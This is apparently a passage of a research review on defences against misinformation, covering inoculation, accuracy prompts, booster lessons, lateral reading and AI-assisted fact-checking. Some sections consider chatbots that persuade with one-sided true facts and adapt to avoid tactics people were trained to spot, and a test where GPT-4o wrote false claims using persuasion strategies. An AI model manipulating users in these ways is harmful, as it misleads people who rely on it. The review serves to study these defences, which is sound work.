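| About 14,200 online players, 2019 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 198 paid participants, 2020 | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.47 |
| 118 paid participants, 2021 | 0.12 (could be chance) | 1.40 |
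| 110 paid participants, 2021 | 0.20 (could be chance) | 0.87 |
| 1,216 online players, 2022 | 0.02 (could be chance) | 0.37 |
| 1,002 Indian adults, 2023 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 2,558 online participants, 2024: game alone | −0.05 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| The same experiment: game plus feedback exercises | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The 2019 gain is hard to interpret. The true headlines in that study were so well known that people rated them near the top of the scale before playing, while the researchers had made up the false ones. Extra doubt could therefore lower ratings of the false headlines much more easily than ratings of the true ones, which would look like discernment. One exception to the pattern is a further test in 2024, with 882 people, which found a small gain in discernment (0.19) and slightly less doubt than before.

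General doubt does more harm when more of what people read is true. In the invented example earlier, Training A made people reject ten more of every hundred false items and twelve more of every hundred true ones. In a feed with 10 false items and 90 true ones, they would reject one more false item and about eleven more true ones. One kind of mistake can also do more harm than the other. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that refusing to believe good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines does more damage than believing that 5G masts cause the disease.

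### Adding a reminder about accuracy

An accuracy prompt is a much simpler intervention that asks people to consider whether something is true, without teaching them how to find out. In the podcast episode *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*, Pennycook explains that people who share a false story often haven't thought about whether it is true, and are instead thinking about whether it is important or will make them look good. Pennycook and Rand, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts improved the quality of the news people were willing to share.

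Van der Linden and Roozenbeek, who support inoculation, criticised prompts in an article for *The Conversation*, reporting that a prompt's effect seemed to disappear after participants had rated a handful of headlines.

Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, tried the two methods together. Their team included Beth Goldberg and Stephan Lewandowsky, who had worked on the original videos. In five studies, 7,286 people judged true and false headlines based on real news. The researchers varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative, for true and false headlines alike.

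The video on emotional language helped people spot the manipulation, as it had before, but it did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. Pairing the video with an accuracy prompt did help, because people believed the true headlines more. One explanation is that people who have just learned to distrust emotional wording need reminding that true stories can use it too.

Another study suggests that an inoculation focused on accuracy may still help only with some falsehoods. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, people who received this kind of inoculation became slightly better at judging false statements that favoured delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11). They did not become better at judging false statements that supported climate action, or at judging true statements.

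### The reply from supporters of inoculation

In October 2025, Simchon and colleagues answered the critics with a reanalysis of 33 experiments involving 37,025 participants. They too used signal detection theory, and they estimated each experiment's effect and the average effect together in a single model. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and neither made people more sceptical overall. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes this as a direct rebuttal of the 2023 reanalysis.

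Combining the data helps because an experiment with 110 people can easily miss a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 that the larger pool may reveal. But it doesn't repair weaknesses that the experiments share, and many tests of *Bad News* used very few true headlines or had no control group. "Reliable" can also mean something other than "true". Experiments like those of Roozenbeek and colleagues compare manipulative posts with neutral ones, and someone can get better at telling these apart without getting better at catching false claims. Lewandowsky and van der Linden both worked on the reanalysis and had helped develop the videos. A reanalysis by a group with no stake in the method would be more convincing, though that is no reason to dismiss their result.

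An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, also found that inoculation improved discernment. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that it covered much more than games. In the studies it shared with the 2023 reanalysis, inoculation mostly seemed to lower belief in real news as well.

In December 2025, Seabrooke and colleagues published a test of the strongest result in the game's favour, the gain of 0.45 among Indian adults. Everyone in the original experiment had rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke's team gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the two sets for about half of them. The AUC hardly changed, and the results were about ten times more likely if the game had no effect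 on discernment than if it had one.

They found no clear increase in doubt either, which counts against the critics' other claim. The study had only two true headlines in each test and no control group, so it could not rule out a small gain. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game teaches too little about honest news, and that some of its tactics are poor signs of falsehood because respectable newspapers also publish polarised coverage. They also suspect that people learn more from examples with feedback than from explicit rules. The 2024 experiment in the table fits this idea, although the gain with feedback was tiny.

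Results also depend on the technique. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested six more videos. All six made people more likely to detect the relevant technique, but only two made them better at telling manipulative content from fair content. Those two covered polarisation and straw-man arguments, which misrepresent what an opponent said. The video on moving the goalposts, or demanding more evidence each time someone meets the last demand, seemed to make people more distrustful of everything. In the study of the three videos on polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts, Biddlestone and colleagues found no change in how 1,583 participants saw non-manipulative content.

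Critics have shown that a drop in belief in falsehoods does not prove better judgement, and that several well-known results for *Bad News* come mostly from people becoming more doubtful in general. Supporters have good evidence that inoculation improves discernment on average if manipulative content counts as unreliable. Any gain in telling true from false is probably small. There is much stronger evidence that people learn to recognise manipulation techniques, but it comes from experiments that asked them to look for those techniques.

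### Using the lesson without being asked

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) left out that question in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. They inserted the video on emotional language into a simulated feed, asked people to behave as they would on a real platform, and recorded how long they spent on each post and which posts they liked or shared.

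In four experiments with 3,832 participants, the video clearly reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts in only one (*d* = 0.16). The feed in that experiment contained only posts that researchers had written to test this technique. When the feed also contained other manipulation techniques, or consisted of real tweets, the video had no detectable effect on sharing. Emotional language in a real tweet is often sincere, so someone could understand the lesson and still share the tweet. This could explain the result for real tweets, but not for the mixed feed of invented posts, where the manipulation was deliberate.

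Similarly, a person asking a chatbot about a tax or a new phone is focused on their question, and nobody prompts them to check whether the last reply contained a false dichotomy. Even people who would pass a recognition test may therefore not use what they learned.

### A briefing built from fact-checks

Guo and colleagues tried to improve on earlier training by measuring which strategies appear in misinformation instead of choosing them by hand. They collected 214,646 claims in 51 languages that fact-checkers had examined between 2019 and 2024. GPT-4o listed up to five persuasion tactics for each claim, and two researchers sorted the resulting 28,000 labels into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fear and fabricated information.

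These figures describe misinformation but don't show how it differs from honest news. Fact-checkers had rated only 4.3% of the claims as true, so there are few true claims to compare the false ones with. If 65% of true claims also appealed to authority, noticing such an appeal wouldn't help a reader judge whether a claim was true. If only 13% did, the appeal would make the odds that the claim was false five times as high.

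The researchers tested their briefing on these 13 groups with 749 American adults in July 2026. The briefing explained how common each group is and which groups tend to appear together, and it included three practice claims. The full version added a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not make a claim false. Each participant then rated 7 true and 13 false claims about events such as the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. GPT-4o had written all the false claims, so the experiment tested protection only against AI-written misinformation.

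| Briefing | Belief in true claims (1–7) | Belief in false claims (1–7) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 |
| Reminder only | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 |
| Accuracy prompt | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Strategies only | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 |
| Strategies and reminder | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 |

Compared with no briefing, the full briefing increased the difference by 0.23 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.58), so an average benefit is plausible but unproven. The evidence for the rise in AUC, from 76% to 80%, is not much stronger, because the rise was not significant in an earlier analysis that included three people who had entered through a leaked link.

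The results are more encouraging for claims about unfamiliar topics, where the full briefing increased the difference by 0.42 points (0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 for familiar topics. The accuracy prompt increased it by only 0.07 for unfamiliar topics. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who lack the facts rely more on how a claim is presented, so a guide to presentation helps them most. However, participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced their answers.

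Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, so the training did not make people cynical. This held even without the reminder that Gemini 2.5 Flash had needed to keep it from doubting true claims.

People in the two strategy groups also dropped out more often (15%, compared with 8% in the other groups), so those who finished may have been more patient or motivated. Sessions with the full briefing took about 33 minutes instead of 26, and some of the benefit may have come from the extra time and effort.

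The same briefing did far more for a language model than for people. When GPT-4o-mini played the parts of American survey respondents, the difference between its ratings of true and false claims rose from 0.77 to 2.06. That is about the same as the difference of 2.05 for human participants without the briefing. Anyone who develops training using simulated readers could badly overestimate its effect on real ones.

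### Giving the strategies to an attacker

A guide to persuasion strategies could also help someone write more persuasive falsehoods. Guo and colleagues tested this only with simulated readers, because they did not think it right to show people so much deliberately persuasive false content. GPT-4o wrote 2,000 false claims about 20 events, some with no guidance and others with increasingly detailed information about the strategies. The most detailed version included which strategies tend to appear together.

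A panel of 100 simulated readers rated the believability of AI-written claims at 2.68 out of 7 when the attacker wrote them without guidance, and at 2.94 when it had information about which strategies appear together. Real claims about the same events, taken from the fact-checkers' records, scored higher, at 3.13. The full briefing lowered the simulated readers' ratings of the AI-written claims by an average of 0.60 points. Briefed readers rated the attacker's most believable claims 0.32 points lower than unbriefed readers had rated the unguided claims.

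Every claim in the test was false, so a reader who disbelieved everything would have done even better than the briefed readers did. The attacker, GPT-4o, also never responded to the defence. It had instructions to use common misinformation strategies, and the briefing taught readers to look for those same strategies. An attacker who knew about the briefing would have good reason to avoid them. The test therefore shows that simulated readers can resist falsehoods that follow familiar patterns, but not what happens when a persuader changes its approach because the reader has recognised the last one.

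### A persuader that uses only true facts

Nadia's chatbot switched to accurate, carefully chosen figures. There is an argument that technique training can't help against this, because it teaches people to recognise features of a message that a calm, true statement doesn't have. A selection of facts is misleading because of what the persuader left out. Since chatbots persuade best with facts, the training would protect people against their less effective tactics.

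The experiments with live chatbots support the premise about facts. The premise about recognisable features holds for the best-known training, since none of the five original videos or six *Bad News* badges covers selective evidence. But a course could cover it. Hiding information was one of the 13 groups of strategies that Guo and colleagues taught, although it was much rarer in their collection than distorting information. That may be partly because GPT-4o identified the strategies from the text of the claims, and it is seldom possible to tell from that text what the writer left out.

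A trained reader has the same difficulty, as Nadia did with the six-month figures. A course can teach the habit of asking questions, such as what happened afterwards or who chose the six months. That could help if people remember to ask and don't depend on the same chatbot for the answer.

It is still an inference that training fails in this situation, because none of the experiments exposed people to a series of accurate but one-sided facts. Roozenbeek and colleagues used invented posts, Pennycook and colleagues used headlines, and Guo and colleagues used single claims that were typically under 20 words long. The larger gain on unfamiliar topics may not carry over to chatbots, even though people often ask them about things they know little about. If that gain came from using presentation as a substitute for knowledge, it should shrink when the presentation contains no signs of manipulation.

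Training might also reduce the effect of selective facts simply by making people doubt everything a chatbot tells them, so an experiment would need a fair chatbot for comparison. Both chatbots would make only accurate claims, but the fair one would present the important evidence on each side, while the selective one would leave out whatever weakened its case. If trained people changed their views less than untrained people with the selective chatbot, but just as much with the fair one, they would have learned to recognise selective evidence.

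## How long protection lasts and how far it carries

Someone who learns to recognise false dichotomies today may not meet a persuasive chatbot for weeks, and the chatbot may use a tactic the lesson left out. Most inoculation experiments show little about either problem, because researchers tested people within minutes and on the material they had just studied. In a few recent experiments, researchers waited weeks or months before testing people, and in some older ones they challenged people's beliefs with arguments the training hadn't covered.

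### Why protection fades

There are two main explanations for why protection fades. One is that the warning in an inoculation message motivates people to defend themselves, and the motivation wears off. If so, a fresh warning should restore the protection. The other is that people forget what they learned, in which case they need to go over the lesson again.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) compared these explanations in five experiments with 11,759 participants in the United States. The experiments tested a text, the game *Bad News* and the video on emotional language. Three also gave some participants a booster, a second treatment about ten days after the first.

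The text refuted the petition in which scientists supposedly declared global warming a hoax. Participants later read a message based on the petition and estimated what share of climate scientists think humans are causing climate change. Players of the game rated the reliability of misleading posts, and viewers of the video rated how manipulative they found a mix of manipulative and neutral posts. The table shows the effects as Cohen's *d*, compared with people who were not inoculated.

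| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video (fifth experiment) | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text's effect fell by more than half in a month, and a second statistical analysis gave only weak evidence that any of it remained without a booster. The inoculation page also included a message about the scientific consensus, so some of the lasting effect may come from people remembering that message rather than resisting the petition.

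The game's effect faded faster, and a five-minute booster game did not clearly restore it, although it improved players' memory of the lesson. The researchers had about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, so they could have missed a small effect. The initial effect of 0.78 was measured only on misleading posts, so some of it may come from players doubting posts in general.

In the fifth experiment, 78% of the video's effect remained after 29 days without a booster, but in earlier experiments with the same video, the effect was no longer detectable within two weeks. The difference may come from the testing. In the earlier experiments, the researchers tested separate groups at each point, so nobody took the test twice. In the fifth, everyone rated ten posts straight after the video, which gave them a chance to practise.

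Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, tested a video with 503 people and a game with 673. They concluded that an immediate test strengthens people's memory of the lesson, and that lessons need this kind of rehearsal to last. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, a systematic review, describes an earlier study of *Bad News* in which the game's effect lasted when players took regular tests but disappeared over two months when they did not.

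Follow-up results can therefore make a lesson look more durable than it would be in ordinary use. Someone who sees a prebunking advert and scrolls on gets no practice unless the advertiser provides it.

### Reminding people or warning them again

In the fifth experiment, Maertens and colleagues compared three boosters. A "threat" video used emotional music and warned people about manipulative content without explaining how the manipulation works. A "memory" video repeated the explanation without the warning. The third booster was a repeat viewing of the original video.

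| Booster | Effect after 29 days (*d*) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| Threat video | 0.26 |
| Original video again | 0.25 |
| Memory video | 0.44 |

These results favour the memory explanation, but the threat video did not increase people's reported motivation to resist misinformation, so the experiment can't show whether greater motivation would have helped.

Memory does not explain everything either. Rewatching the original video raised scores on a 12-point memory test by 0.66 points, slightly more than the memory video did (0.54), yet the memory video gave much better protection. A new explanation of the same idea may help people apply it, or the test may have measured details that don't help people judge a post. Maertens and colleagues propose that motivation helps people learn the lesson and memory largely determines how long it lasts.

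They also found that people lost most of the protection early, much as they forget other material. McGuire had suggested the opposite, that a defence might need a few days to develop. In the third experiment, a 30-second version of the video worked as well as the full version of nearly two minutes. For anyone planning a course, a short first lesson with later reminders therefore looks like a better use of money than a longer one.

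After a month, 48% of the people due for the final test had dropped out in the text experiment, 47% in the game experiment and 60% in the fifth experiment. Dropout rates differed by less than ten percentage points between groups, so the comparisons are reasonably fair. But people who return for a third survey may be more conscientious than most and may remember more.

### Five months after an Instagram advert

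The effect of a much shorter video seems, at first sight, to have lasted much longer. In February 2025, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed a 19-second advert to 375,597 Instagram users in the UK aged 18 to 34 (*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, 2026). The advert warned them about emotional manipulation and used an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", as a weakened example of it.

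Between one and ten days later, the researchers showed users a poll with another invented headline and asked whether it used fearmongering (the correct answer) or a false dilemma. Among users who had watched the advert, 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% of the control group, a difference of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 28) based on 403 answers in each group. Five months later the difference was 22 points (66.4% compared with 44.0%). The earlier adverts on YouTube had improved recognition by only about 5%.

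The two groups may have differed before the campaign began. Instagram did not allow the researchers to assign users at random, so they sensibly used birth months instead, with users born in April, July or October as the control group. But in the other group they polled only people who had watched at least half the advert, about 12% of those it reached, and they could not select control users in the same way. People who keep watching an advert about manipulation may already be more interested in manipulation or better at spotting it. Fewer than 1% of either group answered the first poll, which adds to the uncertainty.

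The gap stayed the same for five months, while the effects in other experiments shrank within weeks. This could be because the gap existed before the advert, in which case it would not be expected to fade. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest instead that a single technique is easy to remember. They acknowledge that more motivated users may have answered the second poll, and they could not tell whether the same people answered both polls.

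The poll was also a weak test of recognition. A user who remembered only that the advert was about frightening headlines could choose "fearmongering" without analysing the headline. The control group scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so something about the headline or the layout seems to have drawn people to the wrong answer. Like the YouTube test, the poll included no fair headline to check whether the advert had made users more suspicious of headlines in general.

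The only behaviour the researchers measured was clicking a link to learn more about prebunking. People who had watched the advert clicked it on 0.31% of the occasions when the poll appeared, compared with 0.11% for the control group. Interest that predated the campaign could explain this difference too. The researchers did not ask whether users believed the headline or would share it.

In a larger project on Twitter/X, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, targeted 967,640 users with either a video on emotional manipulation or a control video. They expected the inoculated users to engage less with negative emotional posts and share less from unreliable sources, but detected neither effect. Many people scroll past adverts, so the study could have missed a small effect among those who watched. Even so, it provides no good evidence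 that recognising manipulation better changes what people share.

### Recognising the same technique in a new subject

PERIL, an American research lab that studies extremism, tested videos about the techniques behind antisemitic claims in two randomised trials, reported in *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* (August 2026). In the first, 2,394 US adults watched either a short video about manufactured doubt or no video. Manufactured doubt is the tactic of raising misleading questions about settled facts, as Holocaust deniers do. PERIL then asked both groups to identify the tactic in a post unrelated to antisemitism.

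| Time of test | Correct, no video | Correct, after video | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 43% | 72% | 29 |
| About 2 weeks later | 58% | 72% | 14 |
| About 4½ weeks later | 63% | 75% | 12 |

The difference shrank because people who had seen no video improved, while those who had watched one did about as well as before. The control group may have learned from repeated testing. Less attentive people may also have dropped out, or the later posts may have been easier. PERIL did not include dropout figures in its brief, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

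After 4½ weeks, 57% of viewers could not recall the video, yet they still recognised the tactic better than people who had never seen it. PERIL concludes that the skill outlasts the memory of watching. Memory was important in the experiments by Maertens and colleagues, but the findings are compatible because those experiments mainly tested what people remembered of the lesson's content, and a person can know what a false dichotomy is without remembering who explained it.

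The trial also compared a human presenter with an AI avatar clearly labeled "AI Generated". Viewers liked and trusted the avatar less but learned just as much from it, except in a 20-second AI version, whose effect was strong at first but lasted less well than the others. Having an avatar read a script is a cheap way to make a video, but the result doesn't show how well an AI system would teach in conversation.

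In the second trial, with 3,698 adults, PERIL tested three more videos, again asking participants to find the technique in an unrelated post. The share who found it rose from 43% to 73% for scapegoating, from 23% to 58% for false causation and from 66% to 87% for collective blame (holding a whole group responsible for what some members do). PERIL reports that viewers did not simply call everything manipulative, but gives no figures for that check.

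The video on collective blame made the claim that Jews are inherently violent seem slightly more credible to viewers. PERIL got the same result when it retested the video and when it tried a slightly different script. Viewers also became much better at recognising the technique the claim used, so a recognition test alone would have made the video look successful.

### Arguments that nobody taught

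PERIL's participants met a familiar technique in a new subject. Inoculation researchers have long made a bolder claim, called umbrella protection, that refuting a few arguments also helps people resist arguments the lesson didn't cover. Researchers who pooled 54 tests of inoculation in 2010 found that messages worked equally well whether they refuted the arguments used in the later attack or different ones. But in McGuire's 1961 experiment, refuting different arguments gave almost no protection against an immediate attack.

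Protection can sometimes extend to a new topic. *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) reports that inoculated people changed their attitudes less than a control group on two of three topics that the inoculation had not covered. This seems to be mainly because people who had seen one set of arguments refuted came up with more objections of their own to another set.

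We have less reason to expect protection against a tactic that the training did not cover. Someone who has learned to spot false dichotomies can recognise one about schools or street crime because the structure is the same, but that lesson gives no obvious help with a misleading choice of dates. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, found that playing *Bad News* helped people resist viral false stories, including ones the game had not shown them, but those stories used the techniques it teaches.

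An adaptive persuader makes the problem harder because it can choose a tactic that the training left out. Suppose a chatbot can use fear, false dichotomies or selective figures, and each shifts untrained people by 10 points. A course on fear and false dichotomies halves the effect of both but does nothing about selective figures. If the chatbot picks tactics at random, the average shift falls from 10 points to 6.7. If it learns to use only selective figures, the shift can stay at 10. An experimenter who tested each tactic equally often would report that the course reduced persuasion by a third, even though it may not reduce the adaptive chatbot's persuasion at all.

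If protection depends mainly on remembering the lesson, people have nothing specific to remember when they meet a tactic they weren't taught. They would need a defence that works without identifying the tactic. Counterarguing is the most promising candidate in these experiments, but it takes some knowledge of the subject and more time than people have when a chatbot makes dozens of claims.

Researchers could test for this umbrella protection by teaching each participant a random selection of tactics and giving the list to one chatbot but not another. If the training also protects against untaught tactics, both chatbots should persuade trained people less than untrained people, and the chatbot with the list should have little advantage. The studies of lasting protection described here could not make this comparison because they used fixed posts, headlines or messages.

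Even a narrow course might slow down a chatbot that has to find out by trial and error which tactics the course left out. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, people stayed for seven turns on average, so a chatbot that wasted two of them on appeals to fear could lose much of its chance to persuade. But a developer could train the system beforehand on conversations with people who had taken the course. A reward model would then tend to score the omitted tactics higher, even if the developer never identified them.

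## Lateral reading when the source is a conversation partner

With lateral reading, Nadia would have checked sources outside the chat, where the second-year figures were. But researchers learned the method by watching people judge websites, and some of its steps can't be done without a website.

### How fact-checkers judge a website

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. One task used articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics, with 64,000 members, is the world's largest professional body of paediatricians. The American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members, split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

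One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before typing its name into Google. He read its Wikipedia entry, which described the split and linked to newspaper reports, and came back to the article after 80 seconds. He noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out" only after he returned, and took it as a coded objection to protecting gay pupils in particular. Lateral reading consists of leaving the page, asking who is behind it, comparing what independent sources say, and then returning to read with that knowledge.

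All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Several historians thought both sites were reliable, and 60% of the students preferred the College. The historians read carefully but focused on the wrong evidence. Seven of them commented on the College article's references, which made it look scholarly, although the list included an online dictionary and two Yahoo News blogs.

In another task, participants had to find out who was behind minimumwage.com, a site that argues against raising the minimum wage. Its parent organisation, the Employment Policies Institute, describes itself as a non-profit research group, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute. After five minutes, the researchers told anyone who hadn't reached the institute's site to look for the sponsor.

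| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time for those who found it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

Leaving the page was not enough. One historian opened a new tab, searched for the site's name without quotation marks and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading the site.

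Mike Caulfield, who teaches digital literacy, turned this kind of expertise into a short routine for students. Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, named its steps:

- *Stop.* Before reading on or sharing, ask whether you know the source and its reputation.
- *Investigate the source.* Find out who is behind it.
- *Find better coverage.* Look for other, more trusted reports on the same subject and see whether experts agree.
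- *Trace.* Follow claims, quotes and images back to their original context.

SIFT replaced checklists that had students examine a single page in depth. Its users can skip the second step, investigating the source, if they can easily find a better one, and this flexibility matters in a chat.

### Teaching it in schools

The best classroom evidence comes from a trial in the six high schools of one American district. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) reports that 271 students had six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course, while 228 took the usual course. The researchers randomised groups of students rather than individuals, and trained the teachers beforehand. Students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews,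 2022) reports that they doubled their scores but still earned only half of the possible points.

The lessons taught students when to trust a source as well as when to doubt it, whereas *Bad News* teaches little about when to trust. In a sample lesson that Wineburg and colleagues published, students look at the website of the Against Malaria Foundation. The site has a plain design, a .com address and prominent requests for money, but a search shows that the foundation is a respected charity, which the evaluator GiveWell rates as highly cost-effective. Students then look at a tweet by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with 280,000 followers, and learn that the US Food and Drug Administration warned him three times about illegal claims for his products. The test partly measured both skills, since two of its tasks asked students to compare a reliable source with a dubious one, and students who distrusted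 everything could not have done well on those.

Smaller studies found large changes in what students do. In an online college course described in *Lateral reading* (2021), the number of students who read laterally rose from 3 to 67 out of 87. *Measuring what matters* reports that signs of lateral reading rose from 7% to 61% of 109 answers after five lessons in a ninth-grade biology class. Neither comparison had a control group, though another cause for such large increases seems unlikely.

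Students who left the page did not always reach the right answer. Some in the biology class discovered that Exxon Mobil had funded a website about climate change and took this as a sign that the site was credible. *Althea* (2026) similarly summarises earlier research as showing that lessons improve both strategy and accuracy, but that students still rely on weak clues about who is trustworthy.

The biology students also knew they were supposed to investigate, because the question included an instruction to use any online resources they liked. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023) studied 2,278 students in a Canadian programme and found that, before the lessons, the students often said they preferred lateral reading strategies but rarely used them. As with technique training, people who do well on a test that calls for the skill may not use it in ordinary life.

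*Measuring what matters* also raises a problem with tests of inoculation. In many misinformation experiments, people rate screenshots and can't look anything up. One test of an inoculation game used an invented tweet that blamed left-wing extremist groups for damaging the world economy, and players were supposed to reject it as polarising. The respected magazine *Foreign Policy* once ran a similar headline about far-right extremism. A reader who could look up the magazine would have had good reason to trust the article despite its headline.

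### When searching increases belief in falsehoods

Advice to "look it up" can backfire. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles, and some were encouraged or required to search online first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their ratings served as the correct answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how searching changed the share of articles people rated as true.

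| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some people searched, others did not | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. People rated an article before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3. As in 2, three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5. As in 1, with Google searches required and recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

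In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed to "false".

Searching clearly made people believe more false articles, but its effect on discernment is less clear because they also believed more true ones. Belief in true articles rose by more than belief in false ones in the first and fifth experiments, and by less in the other three. People in those three had given an answer before they searched, which may have changed how they used what they found. Much of the overall pattern looks like a response bias towards "true", the opposite of the bias that *Bad News* often produced.

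Aslett and colleagues think the cause is poor search results. Reliable outlets often ignore a false story, so a search for its details mostly finds sites that repeat it. One article in the fifth experiment described an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used this phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, whereas none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. Across the false articles, 77% of searches that copied the headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People who saw only very reliable results were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched.

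The researchers did not randomise the search results, so people who got poor results may have differed in other ways. Exact copying also made up only about 9% of searches. Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, found a broader version of the same pattern in the 765 recorded searches about misleading articles. People who were fooled had used more of the headline's words and searched slightly less often than those who got it right (1.5 times on average, compared with 1.8). Later searches tended to return better sources.

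These experiments are weaker evidence against lateral reading than they first appear. Participants were encouraged to search but didn't get six lessons in how to do it, and many looked up the story instead of the publisher. The historian who searched for minimumwage.com made a related mistake. But most people who check a chatbot's claim won't have had six lessons either, and the easiest search terms for them to use are the chatbot's own words.

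### Asking an AI to do the checking

Asking a second AI system is faster than searching, but people can adopt its mistakes. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points. Fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 narrowed it by 4.5 points, but this could be chance, so the experiment does not show that AI checks reduced discernment overall.

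The harm was limited to particular headlines. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones, labelled 4 false and gave uncertain answers about the rest. People became 13 points less likely to believe the true headlines it labelled false and 9 points more likely to believe the false headlines it gave uncertain answers about. The human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT could rarely do.

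That model is obsolete, and its error rate can't be used to judge current systems. AI can improve people's accuracy while they are using it. Conner-Simons reports in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* that 67 people were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help.

In a more recent experiment, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026, *The Decision to Verify*) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, along with answers from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that was wrong half the time. Participants could check the answers however they liked, including by questioning the chatbot or pressing a button to search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Those who consulted another AI source gave more accurate answers, but those who searched the web did not.

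This is weak evidence that a second AI is the better checker. Participants chose their own methods, so people who were already good at judging AI answers may have been more likely to ask another chatbot. The researchers had also taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, which put web searchers at a disadvantage. One question was which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion India-focused fund in 2025. None had, but the chatbot's answer was BlackRock. Searches turned up investments that such firms had made in other years, and 2025 investments made by others. Someone in a hurry could easily mistake a partial match for confirmation.

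Some participants checked everything and others checked nothing, depending more on their existing opinion of chatbots than on the answer they were given. Wrong answers also got more agreement when the chatbot used a warm, emoji-filled style. Both findings are a problem for any defence that depends on the user becoming suspicious.

People who turn to a search engine to check what an AI told them may find an AI-written summary at the top of the page. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health issues, with or without an AI summary. Summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes more favourable by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and summaries that stressed harms made them less favourable by about as much. The researchers made the summaries one-sided on purpose, so the experiment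 doesn't measure how often real summaries are slanted.

### What changes in a chat

No published trial appears to have taught people lateral reading and then tested them against a live AI persuader. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closest, but its chatbot was mistaken rather than persuasive, and participants received no training. The following points are therefore inferences from how lateral reading works.

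Lateral reading is harder in a chat because there may be no author to investigate. Fact-checkers could expose minimumwage.com within minutes because a *New York Times* reporter had already visited the supposed office of the institute behind it and found no sign of the institute. Reporters can do this for a public website that looks the same to everyone, but they can't examine a private conversation. Looking up the company that built the model doesn't help much, because many operators with different aims can use the same model, and users can't normally see an operator's instructions.

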